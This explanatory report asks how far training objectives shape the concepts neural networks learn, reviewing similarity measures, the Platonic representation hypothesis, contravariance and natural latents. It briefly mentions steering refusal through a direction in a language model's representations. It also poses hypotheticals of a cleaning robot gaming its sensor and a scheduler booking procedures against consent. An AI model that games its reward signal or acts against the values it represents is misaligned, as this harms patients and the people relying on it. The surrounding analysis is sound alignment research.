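# How Much Learned Concepts Depend on the Training Objective, and Whether AI Systems Will Share Human Value Concepts

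## What representations, training objectives and shared concepts are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training changes the weights little by little until the network scores well on some measure. In the process, the network learns to sort its inputs into internal categories that nobody programmed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

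A learner's categories may come from the world. Animals fall into species, and anything that learns from enough animals will pick that up. Or the categories may come from training, which favours whatever distinctions help with the task. The question is whether two learners that see the same world but are rewarded for different things will form the same concepts. Suppose two networks train on the same million street photographs, one to name the make of each car and the other to fill in missing patches of the picture. Both will presumably learn something that corresponds to wheels. It is much less clear that both will learn something that corresponds to "taxi", let alone "parked illegally".

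Whether AI systems share human concepts matters in practice because people state their values using concepts such as harm, consent, honesty and fairness. If most learners arrive at roughly these concepts whatever their training objective, getting an AI system to respect human values will take less work. Otherwise, a system could follow an instruction about consent while applying a slightly different concept from the human one, and the difference might show only in unusual cases.

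### From an input to a vector

A photograph enters a network as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The first layer combines these numbers into a new list, and each later layer does the same to the list before it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes the whole network as a chain of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. The representation of an input at layer $l$ is the output of the first $l$ functions, a vector of $D$ numbers, one per neuron. Stacking the vectors for $N$ inputs gives a table with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. Most claims about what a network has learned are based on tables like this.

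In this report, a concept is a distinction that a system represents and can apply to new cases. Barez and colleagues use the word "bank" as an example. It has two meanings, but the concept of a financial institution stays much the same across sentences, and this stability makes it a concept. They add that a network's concept may have no natural description in human language.

A concept can appear in the vectors as a direction. Let $h(x)$ be the representation of input $x$ and $\phi$ a fixed direction in the same space. If the concept lies along $\phi$, the projection $\phi^{\top}h(x)$ measures how strongly it is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the representation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Researchers have found such a direction for refusal in language models, and can push a model towards or away from refusing a request by adding or subtracting it. This description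 works often enough to be useful, though Barez and colleagues list several representations it does not fit. A similar but weaker property is that a simple boundary separates the values of a concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that this can hold even where no consistent direction leads from one value to the next. Pictures of three objects might lie on one side of a boundary and pictures of four on the other, while the step from three to four points one way for apples and another way for cars.

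A concept can also be a cluster, a region where similar inputs have vectors close together. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes an extreme version called neural collapse. The hypothesis is that late in a classifier's training, the vectors of each class converge towards a single point, and these points spread out evenly. If the collapse were complete, the point for "beagle" would be as far from the point for "terrier" as from the point for "lorry".

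That example suggests a third way to look for concepts, by ignoring the individual vectors and recording only how similar each pair of inputs is. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) calls this record the kernel of a representation and defines it as the inner product $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$. If two networks have different numbers of neurons, their vectors can't be compared directly, but their kernels can, because both have one entry for each pair of inputs. People can't report such vectors, but they can judge similarity. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) takes its human similarities from 4.7 million judgments in which people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out.

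### Kinds of training objective

A training objective consists of a task and a loss function, which is a formula for the number that training is meant to lower on that task.

In supervised training the task is to predict labels that people supplied. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{c} y_{i,c}\,\log \hat{y}_{i,c}$$

where $\hat{y}_{i,c}$ is the probability that the network gives to label $c$ for input $i$, and $y_{i,c}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Only the correct label therefore contributes. If the label on a photograph is "beagle" and the network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3.

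Self-supervised training does without human labels and makes its targets from the data. Contrastive training is one branch of it. The method SimCLR takes an image $x_i$, makes an altered copy $x_j$ (say, a crop with the colours changed), and lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i), f(x_j))/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i), f(x_k))/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity score, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near from far, and $k$ runs over the copy and the other images in the batch. The loss falls when the two versions of the beagle are close together and the other images are further away. The choice of alteration matters a lot, because a network that has to match a recoloured beagle with the original can lower its loss by discarding colour.

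Generative training asks the network to reconstruct or predict the data itself. For images, a masked autoencoder hides some patches and fills them in from the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of $M$ hidden patches, $x_i$ holds the true pixel values and $\hat{x}_i$ the guesses. With the beagle's ear hidden, the loss depends on how close the guessed pixels come to the real ear, including its exact shade and texture.

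Language models do the same with text, and the hidden part is always the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \Pr(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model computes the probability of the next token. The network turns the context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, each possible next token $y$ has its own vector $\gamma(y)$, and $\Pr(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y))$. If the context is "He signed only because they threatened him, so he never really gave his ...", a network that gives a high probability to "consent" has a lower loss than one that gives it to "address".

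Image-text training is contrastive training in which the two views are an image and its caption. CLIP, the best-known example, has one network for images and one for text. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, divided by $\tau$. The loss in its standard form is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

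The first term measures how well the model picks the beagle photograph's caption from the $N$ captions, and the second measures how well it picks the photograph that belongs to the caption "a beagle asleep on a sofa".

Reward training works differently, because there is no correct answer for each input. An agent acts, receives rewards $r_t$ as it goes, and training raises the expected total

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]$$

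which amounts to lowering a loss of $-J$. A program that learns a video game from its score is the standard example. The agent's own actions also decide which inputs it meets next, so two agents in the same game can end up with quite different data. Language models go through reward training too. Their first broad training, or pretraining, is next-word prediction, and in the later stage called post-training developers often reward the answers that human raters prefer.

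### The loss, the task and the goal

"Objective" can mean the formula, the task or something else, and people arguing about whether objectives shape concepts easily switch between these meanings.

Supervised training, contrastive training, next-word prediction and CLIP all minimize the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct option. They differ in the options, which the task determines. The task can also change while the loss function stays the same. For example, if the labels "beagle" and "terrier" are replaced with the single label "dog", distinguishing the breeds no longer helps the network lower its loss.

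Published comparisons of training objectives seldom isolate a single factor. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, sort 64 vision models into supervised, self-supervised and image-text groups. The groups differ in loss and task, and they also tend to differ in training data and architecture, as the paper acknowledges. When a study of this kind reports an effect of "the objective", any of these differences could be responsible.

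A goal is what a trained agent acts to bring about. Unlike the loss and the task, which are part of the training procedure, it belongs to the agent. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its sensor registers a clean floor. After training, it might act to keep floors clean or to keep the sensor reading low, and both goals earn the same reward as long as nobody covers the sensor. The formula for $J$ does not determine which goal the robot has. A network that only labels photographs has a loss and a task, but it hardly makes sense to ask about its goal.

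### How researchers measure similarity

Every measure of similarity between representations must ignore some differences. For example, the order of neurons is arbitrary, so a measure that changed when they were renumbered would be useless. Measures differ in how much else they ignore.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each of two systems, the researcher makes a table of how dissimilar the system's representations are for every pair of inputs, then computes the correlation between the two tables. With cosine distance, a common choice, rotating a system's representation space or changing its overall scale doesn't affect the result. RSA also reduces the comparison to one number, and Takahashi and colleagues illustrate how a model that only separates animals from vehicles can score about as well against human judgments as one that also gets the individual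 animals right.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close cousin. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors that two models produce for the same inputs, one row per input, with each column shifted so that its mean is zero. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced to this field in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

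where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator looks opaque, but it equals a simple sum: for every pair of inputs, take their similarity in one model times their similarity in the other, and add up the products. The denominator brings the score into the range from 0 to 1.

CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but its score can change when the vectors are stretched along some directions and not others. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores every reversible linear change generally gives every representation the same score once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. This is a reason for a measure to be sensitive to such stretches, even though the next layer of a network can undo them. CKA avoids this problem, but it weights each direction by how much the vectors vary along it, so its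 score barely changes when two models differ on a distinction that accounts for little of the variation.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at the immediate surroundings of each input. For input $i$, let $S(\phi_i)$ be the set of its $k$ closest inputs in the first model and $S(\psi_i)$ the same set in the second. The overlap is

$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}(\phi_i, \psi_i) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lvert S(\phi_i) \cap S(\psi_i) \rvert$$

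averaged over all inputs. Huh and colleagues mostly use $k = 10$ with about a thousand inputs. If the two models share three of a picture's ten neighbours, that picture scores 0.3, against roughly 0.01 for neighbours drawn at random. The measure ignores the order of the neighbours, their distances, and everything outside the neighbourhood. This is partly deliberate: their example is that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not be critical. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give one the image and the other its caption.

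A linear probe is a narrower test of whether a network's vectors contain particular information in an easily readable form. The researcher freezes the network, collects its vectors for a set of labelled inputs, and trains a simple linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the information is present in that form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool to study what information each layer makes available. A probe doesn't measure how the rest of the space is arranged or whether the network uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that the score also varies with the choice of classifier and the data used to train it.

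Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) connects the lower layers of network B to the upper layers of network A through a single simple layer, and trains only that layer. The stitching penalty is the loss of the combined network minus the loss of A on its own. A penalty near zero means that B's representation works about as well for A's upper layers as A's own. Stitching ignores information that those upper layers do not need. For example, appending a thousand random numbers to every vector lowers CKA, but the stitching layer can drop them. This tolerance is also a weakness. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that networks can be stitched together successfully even when they represent very different information.

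### What it could mean to share a concept

These measures test different senses in which two systems can share a concept. In the weakest sense, they share it if the same information is present in both, which a linear probe tests. A stronger sense requires both systems to treat the same cases as similar. RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap test this, though each misses some differences. In a third sense, two systems share a concept if they apply it in the same way to new cases, whatever their internal representations.

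Raw agreement can overstate how similarly two models behave. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will match on which items they get right or wrong in 82% of cases by chance. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, therefore include Cohen's kappa, a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and would be zero here. The choice of test cases matters as well. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models can look alike because the inputs were easy, then behave differently on unfamiliar ones. They also find that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer (unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference), but models that behave alike may have quite different representations.

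Suppose a hospital wants its AI scheduling system to respect human values, and tells it never to book a procedure without the patient's consent. A probe might show that the system's vectors separate case notes with consent from those without. This establishes only that the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two groups of notes. The system might never use that information, or the probe might be detecting something that usually accompanies consent, such as a signature. The hospital needs the system to treat a signature given under sedation as people would, as closer to no consent than to consent, even if no such case came up in training. This requires the system to agree with people about which cases are similar and how to judge new ones. Two AI models could match each other closely on consent and both be wrong about the sedated patient.

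Even that would not be enough for the hospital, because a system could classify every case correctly and still book the procedure if it acts to keep the operating theatre full. Whether two models share a concept, whether a model shares it with people, and whether a model that has the concept acts on it are separate questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others. There is also a dispute over whether consent is similar enough to concepts like "dog" or "wheel" for findings about objects to apply to it.

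## The case that the world fixes which concepts are learned

Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too little information to single out one meaning from all the possible ways of dividing up what a baby sees, so the baby must already have most of the candidate concepts before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take this as evidence that people's concepts largely converge without anyone arranging it. But people also share a brain design, which could explain the convergence just as well. A stronger claim is that the world largely determines which concepts are learned, so that a learner with a different design and a different training objective would still end up with roughly the same ones.

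In a sensible version of this view, small or narrowly trained networks can learn odd categories, but the training objective matters less as learners become more capable and their training becomes broader. If consent is one of the concepts that the structure of the world favours, a capable enough version of the hospital's scheduling system will have something close to the human concept, whatever its training rewarded.

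### One reality behind pictures and text

Huh and colleagues opened the current debate in 2024 with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They start from the idea that one reality produces every kind of data. For example, the same street scene can give rise to a photograph and a written description. A vision network receives only photographs and a language model only text, but the statistics of both datasets depend on the same streets. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things.

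Huh and colleagues first grouped 78 vision models, which differed in architecture, objective and training data, by how many of a standard set of tasks each could do well, and measured the neighbour overlap within each group. Models that solved more tasks resembled one another more. They then compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models. The highest overlap was about 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with most of the difference unexplained. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* attributes much of the apparent global convergence to model size, though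 the overlap of local neighbourhoods remains after its correction.

Why should pictures and text lead to the same geometry at all? Huh and colleagues give a proof for an idealized case. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of data records every event without loss, so each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to judge whether they came from nearby moments or from random ones. The best it can do is to make the inner product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information

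$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance. If beagles and leads turn up together eight times as often as chance predicts, the value is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Because the recording is lossless, this number is the same for the pictures as for the words, and the two learners arrive at the same kernel. Huh and colleagues checked the idea on colours. Counting which colours occur together in small photographs gave a layout of colours close to the one people perceive, and so did models that had learned which words occur together in text.

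Real data leave out some information about the world. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that two models can't converge if their data contain different information. They suggest that the amount of shared information limits alignment, and in a preliminary test they found that longer, more detailed captions matched the images better. The limit could be low for many value-relevant concepts, such as consent, since a photograph of a signed form doesn't show whether the patient was sedated.

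In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published a more general proof in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a self-supervised method that gives two views of the same thing matching representations while keeping representations spread out overall. If the paired views in every kind of data link the same states of the world, then networks trained separately, one on images and one on text, learn the same representation up to a rotation. This is because if each photograph and each caption identifies its scene uniquely, each is a relabelling of the scene, so the networks are solving the same problem under different labels. The proof also requires the best solution to be unique up to rotation, which Balestriero and LeCun prove for one version of the loss under a technical condition.

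This theorem is probably the clearest statement of the world-first view so far, but it also shows a dependence on training. The world fixes the representation only if a designer chooses training pairs that have nothing in common except the world. Two crops of one photograph share its lighting and camera angle, so a network trained to match them may devote part of its representation to lighting, which no caption can match. Two separate photographs of the same scene share only the scene. In the experiments, a text model with 109 million weights, trained on pairs of texts about the same web image, reached an overlap of 0.184 with a standard vision model, compared with 0.154 for a next-word predictor with 72 billion weights.

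### Three reasons for training to end in the same place

Shared data would not produce shared concepts if training could settle on any of a million ways to fit the data. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect otherwise, each tied to one part of the standard recipe, in which training looks for

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{dataset}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f, x)\big] + \mathcal{R}(f)$$

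Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the network can compute, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\mathcal{R}$ is any preference for simple functions, whether a programmer adds it or it comes with the training method.

Under the multitask scaling hypothesis, the loss and the data constrain a network's representation more when they require it to do more tasks. Let $S_i$ be the set of representations that are good enough for task $i$. A network that has to do $N$ tasks needs a representation in $S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N$, and adding a task can shrink this set but never enlarge it. For example, a network that only names car makes can ignore the road surface, but it has to represent the surface if it must also predict braking distances. Some objectives amount to many tasks at once. Next-word prediction includes predicting the text of recipes, proofs and court judgments, and a masked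 autoencoder faces a new reconstruction problem with every random choice of patches to hide.

The step about sets is valid, but a smaller set need not be more uniform. If a hundred solutions shrink to two, those two could be as different as any pair in the original hundred, and only experiments that vary the number of tasks can show whether the remaining solutions resemble each other. The argument also removes the dependence on the objective by making the objectives themselves similar. Two networks that each train on a few tasks can have very different objectives, but two that train on nearly everything have nearly the same objective, which might be the reason if they converge.

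The capacity hypothesis concerns $\mathcal{F}$, the set of functions a network can represent. If a best representation exists for the usual objectives, two small networks may both be incapable of it and learn different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it. This argument works well for networks with the same objective. For different objectives, it also needs the assumption, which Huh and colleagues state, that the objectives have similar optima. If naming cars and filling in missing patches have different best representations, larger networks will each get closer to their own optimum, and their representations could become less similar as they grow.

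A huge network might still fit the data in some needlessly complicated way of its own. According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, though, deep networks tend towards simple fits even when the loss doesn't reward simplicity, and the tendency strengthens with size. Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* establishes something similar in a toy case, networks made entirely of linear layers. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss do not share a representation. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a little after each small batch of data, reaches only solutions in which two networks of different width and depth, trained on different data, have the same representation at every pair of layers, up to a rotation. The shared solution is therefore a result of the training method and not of the loss alone. It is less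 clear what this implies about people, because their brains learn by some other method and different things may be simple for them.

Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that must do well on many tasks. A program that only predicts protein structures might do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality in general. They also mention that some of the convergence they observe among today's models could instead come from developers' shared habits, since developers often aim for human-like performance and build for the same hardware.

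### Why harder tasks should leave fewer solutions

In neuroscience, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins used a version of the multitask argument to explain why artificial networks that learn to recognize objects come to resemble the brain's visual areas, although nobody designed them to. Their contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike those solutions are. Almost any network can tell a circle from a square on a grey background, but far fewer can recognize a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light. Those that can, including brains, plausibly do it in similar ways.

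In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of this principle. They distinguish two ways in which a layer of network A can match a layer of network B. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a shift turns A's vectors into B's. In strong alignment, the neurons of A and B pair off one to one, and paired neurons behave the same apart from a change of scale. Although strong alignment looks far more demanding, weak alignment implies it on a hard task.

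The reason lies in the nonlinear step between layers. A common choice is $\max(t, 0)$, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron therefore has a kink at the point where it switches on, and a linear map can neither remove a kink nor create one. If two networks match linearly both before and after this step, their kinks must be in the same places, and so their neurons correspond. This applies only to neurons that the task uses, meaning that some inputs switch them on, others switch them off, and the next layer takes their output into account. Let $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of such neurons in layer $\ell$ with which a network of the given architecture can bring the loss down to $\varepsilon$. This number is the paper's measure of how hard the task is. If layer $\ell$ of network A has $d_\ell$ neurons, then

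$$\text{share of A's neurons with an exact match in B} \;\geq\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

For example, if a task forces a layer of 768 neurons to use at least 600 of them, at least 78% of the neurons must match. A second theorem assumes even less. Suppose only the final layers of A and B match linearly, and neither network has redundant neurons. Then, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights, the match spreads backwards through the networks one layer at a time. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. Roughly, it happens because any disagreement in an early layer would grow at each nonlinear step and eventually show in the output.

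Both theorems also have approximate versions, which matters because real networks never match exactly. The assumptions are more worrying. Real networks may contain many redundant neurons. Yamins and Nayebi reply that larger language models keep achieving lower losses, which is indirect evidence that they use the extra capacity. The exceptional weights would have zero probability only if weights were drawn evenly from all possible values. Training might favour the exceptions, although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to think so. They also cite experiments with recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more alike across training runs, even as the weights became more different.

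Even if these assumptions hold, the theorems only compare two networks that solve the same task. They could be true even if every objective produced different concepts, as long as all networks trained on the same objective learned the same ones. So contravariance is a reason to think that random starting weights don't matter much, but it gives little direct support to the claim that objectives don't matter much. Yamins and Nayebi describe the Platonic hypothesis as a separate claim about different tasks in the same world, for which researchers have observed much lower alignment. Whether the principle extends to human concepts depends on whether people and AI systems face the same hard task, which is plausible for recognizing objects and less obvious for judging consent.

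### Natural latents

The arguments so far concern whole representations, but a related argument from AI alignment research starts with single concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has done the most to develop, is that many kinds of mind will use roughly the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few summaries such as temperature capture nearly everything about the molecules in one corner that helps predict those in the opposite corner. A mind with limited memory that has to predict the gas will benefit from tracking temperature, whatever it uses the predictions for.

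Natural latents are Wentworth and Lorell's attempt to make this precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as two regions of the gas. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that $\Lambda$ screens the parts off from each other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

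Once the temperature is known, looking at one region gives no further information about the other. The second, redundancy, is that each part alone reveals $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \leq \varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, and $\varepsilon$ is small. A thermometer in either region gives nearly the same reading.

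The central theorem is that if one latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and another latent $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. When both conditions hold exactly, redundancy means that $\Lambda'$ can be computed from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ with the same result. Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so the two results are independent too. Independent quantities are certain to agree only if neither varies, so each value of $\Lambda$ allows just one value of $\Lambda'$. If the conditions hold with errors $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after learning $\Lambda$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$.

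Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where beforehand every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The parts are two runs of 1,000 flips each. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the second run from the first. It satisfies redundancy approximately, since either run alone is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03.

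To quantify the error, let $\Lambda'$ be the majority result of the first run, heads or tails. The first run determines $\Lambda'$ completely, and the second nearly does, since the two runs' majorities almost always agree unless the bias is close to one half. About 6% of the possible biases lie within 0.03 of one half, and for those the majority is close to a fair toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given the second run should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact figure is 0.058. By the theorem, the bias determines $\Lambda'$ to within about 0.12 bits. $\Lambda'$ isn't a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If you know only that heads came up more often, learning that the first run had 950 heads still greatly improves your prediction of the second.

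Now suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents. Assume that each agent's latent satisfies mediation, as a full explanation of how the parts are connected should. Then Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same concept under different names.

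Neither goals nor training objectives appear in this theorem. An arsonist and a firefighter who make the same predictions about a burning house can translate each other's natural latents, even though they want opposite things. The theorem doesn't show that either will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the parts, which suits a system that can pass along only limited information. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from each part, which suits a system that must avoid relying on any single input.

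### Where the assumptions can fail

The theorem requires the agents to agree in their predictions, and training objectives can affect whether they do. The network from the previous section that names the make of each car makes no predictions about most of the photograph, while the one that fills in missing patches predicts all of it, so they have no shared set of predictions to which the theorem could apply. Even two systems that predict the same things will usually differ on rare cases, which are the ones that matter for the sedated patient. The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the predictions agree. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that capable agents will need to predict most of the world whatever their goals. That seems right for temperature and solid objects, but it is less clear for distinctions that are worth predicting only for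 some goals.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same parts. This is easy for two regions of a gas, but a conversation between a doctor and a patient can be divided in many ways, and a latent that is natural under one division may not be natural under another.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be determined with certainty from each part of a system, and the parts are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate, and their clearest examples are gases, dice and slow-changing features of random processes. It is a separate question whether fairness or consent can be inferred from many different parts of the world, as temperature can be from many different parts of a gas.

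Another limit is that translation only requires Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, and that function can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof of the converse relies on the possibility that Bob uses the raw data of $X_1$ as his latent. If Alice's latent is temperature, Bob could then compute it from a complete list of molecules, even if he has never thought of temperature. This is close to the weakest sense of sharing a concept, in which the information is merely present. For Bob to share the concept in a stronger sense, he must represent the natural latent separately, and the only argument that he will is the informal one about limited room and unreliable inputs.

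### Moving a representation from one language model to another

The theory leaves so much open that experiments have to show how far real networks converge. In *Plato's Key*, a November 2026 report from Stanford's Hazy Research group, Cheng, Liu and colleagues describe a particularly direct experiment, which tested whether one language model can use another's representation in place of its own.

Suppose a recipient model receives the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it would complete with "Berlin". The researchers take the vector that a second model, the donor, produces at the word "France". They convert it and insert it into the recipient at the word "Germany", leaving everything else alone. If the recipient now answers "Paris", its later layers have used the donor's vector to look up the capital of France. The conversion is very restricted:

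$$\hat{z}_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A)$$

where $z_A$ is the donor's vector, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average vectors, $R$ is a rotation (reflections count too) and $s$ is a single number that adjusts the overall scale. A rotation leaves all the angles between the centred vectors as they were, so the conversion can work only if the donor's arrangement of countries already resembles the recipient's.

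Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion weights. They used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, keeping for each pair only the facts that both models answered correctly. They fitted the rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on subjects not used in the fitting. In the median pair, the recipient gave the donor's answer 41% of the time. Inserting the recipient's own vector for a subject such as "France" worked only 55% of the time, so the donor's converted vector worked about three quarters as often. Random or shuffled rotations never worked more than 2.2% of the time. More flexible conversions seldom helped. A trained neural network beat the rotation significantly in one pair out of 20 and did worse in 11.

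Two further results suggest that the models share a common structure, rather than pairs of them just happening to match. Rotating from model A to model C through model B kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy, and a version that used only 256 dimensions of each model kept 74%. A donor model's vector also retrieved 18% of the facts that the recipient had stored but failed to recall by itself.

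This is much better evidence than a similarity score, because the recipient model has to use the foreign vector. The experiment shows that developer, size and architecture make surprisingly little difference to how language models represent countries and authors. But it doesn't test whether the objective makes a difference, because all 12 models were base models, trained only to predict the next word. Facts that both models already recall are also a favourable case, since huge amounts of text link France to Paris.

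Other studies of text models also support this view. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), one model learned from English and another from French. On 1,173 test sentences, comparing the raw vectors matched an English sentence to its French translation 0.2% of the time. After a single rotation, the success rate rose to 88.7%. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between the vectors of different text models without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if each model arranged its vectors in its own way. But all of these models learned from human writing, so the shared structure could come from how people describe the world as easily as from the world itself.

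### Fifty-nine models of matter

Models of molecules and materials help check this last point, since many of them learn from physical data and were not trained on natural language. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues at MIT, 2025) compares 59 models. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms and learn, under supervision, to predict energies and forces. Others learn by self-supervision from text codes for molecules or from protein sequences, and a few are ordinary language models. The researchers fed the models structures from five datasets, recorded the last hidden layer and compared the results using four measures, mainly one related to neighbour overlap.

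The models that read text codes and the models that read atomic positions had clearly related representations. Their similarity scores were lower than those between models with the same kind of input, but higher than the best scores Huh and colleagues had found between language and vision models. Protein models that read sequences and protein models that read structures matched almost twice as well as the best pairs of text-code and atomic-position models did for small molecules. The more accurately a model predicted the energy of a material, the closer its representation was to that of the most accurate model, both within and across families of models. MACE-OFF was an exception on small molecules, where it was accurate but its representation was unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it is stuck in a solution that doesn't generalize, and it did worse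 than another model on a broader chemical test.

These results cover more variety in objectives than *Plato's Key* does, although the inputs, architectures and data vary too. They also show that high similarity can reflect a shared failure to learn. When the researchers gave materials models large molecules unlike anything in their training, nearly all the models predicted energies badly, yet their representations became more alike by the global measures. The models had collapsed onto similar representations that lacked key information about the molecules.

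On familiar materials, models with the same training data and very different architectures were consistently more alike than models with the same architecture and different training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the representations of today's materials models still depend on limited training data, and that a universal representation of matter would require much more diverse data.

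## The case that training fixes which concepts are learned

Critics of the world-first view would expect training data to matter as much as it did for the materials models. They think the world contains far more distinctions than any learner could keep, and that training determines which ones it keeps.

One version of this view holds that the objective determines which concepts a network learns, because the network keeps whatever lowers its loss and training puts no pressure on it to keep anything else. Another version holds that today's models have similar concepts because they learn from the same human-made text and images, so the similarity is little evidence about a system that learned from different data. Both versions could be true, but their predictions differ. If the objective determines the concepts, two networks trained on identical data should still learn different concepts when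 their tasks differ.

### Eight objects and three learners

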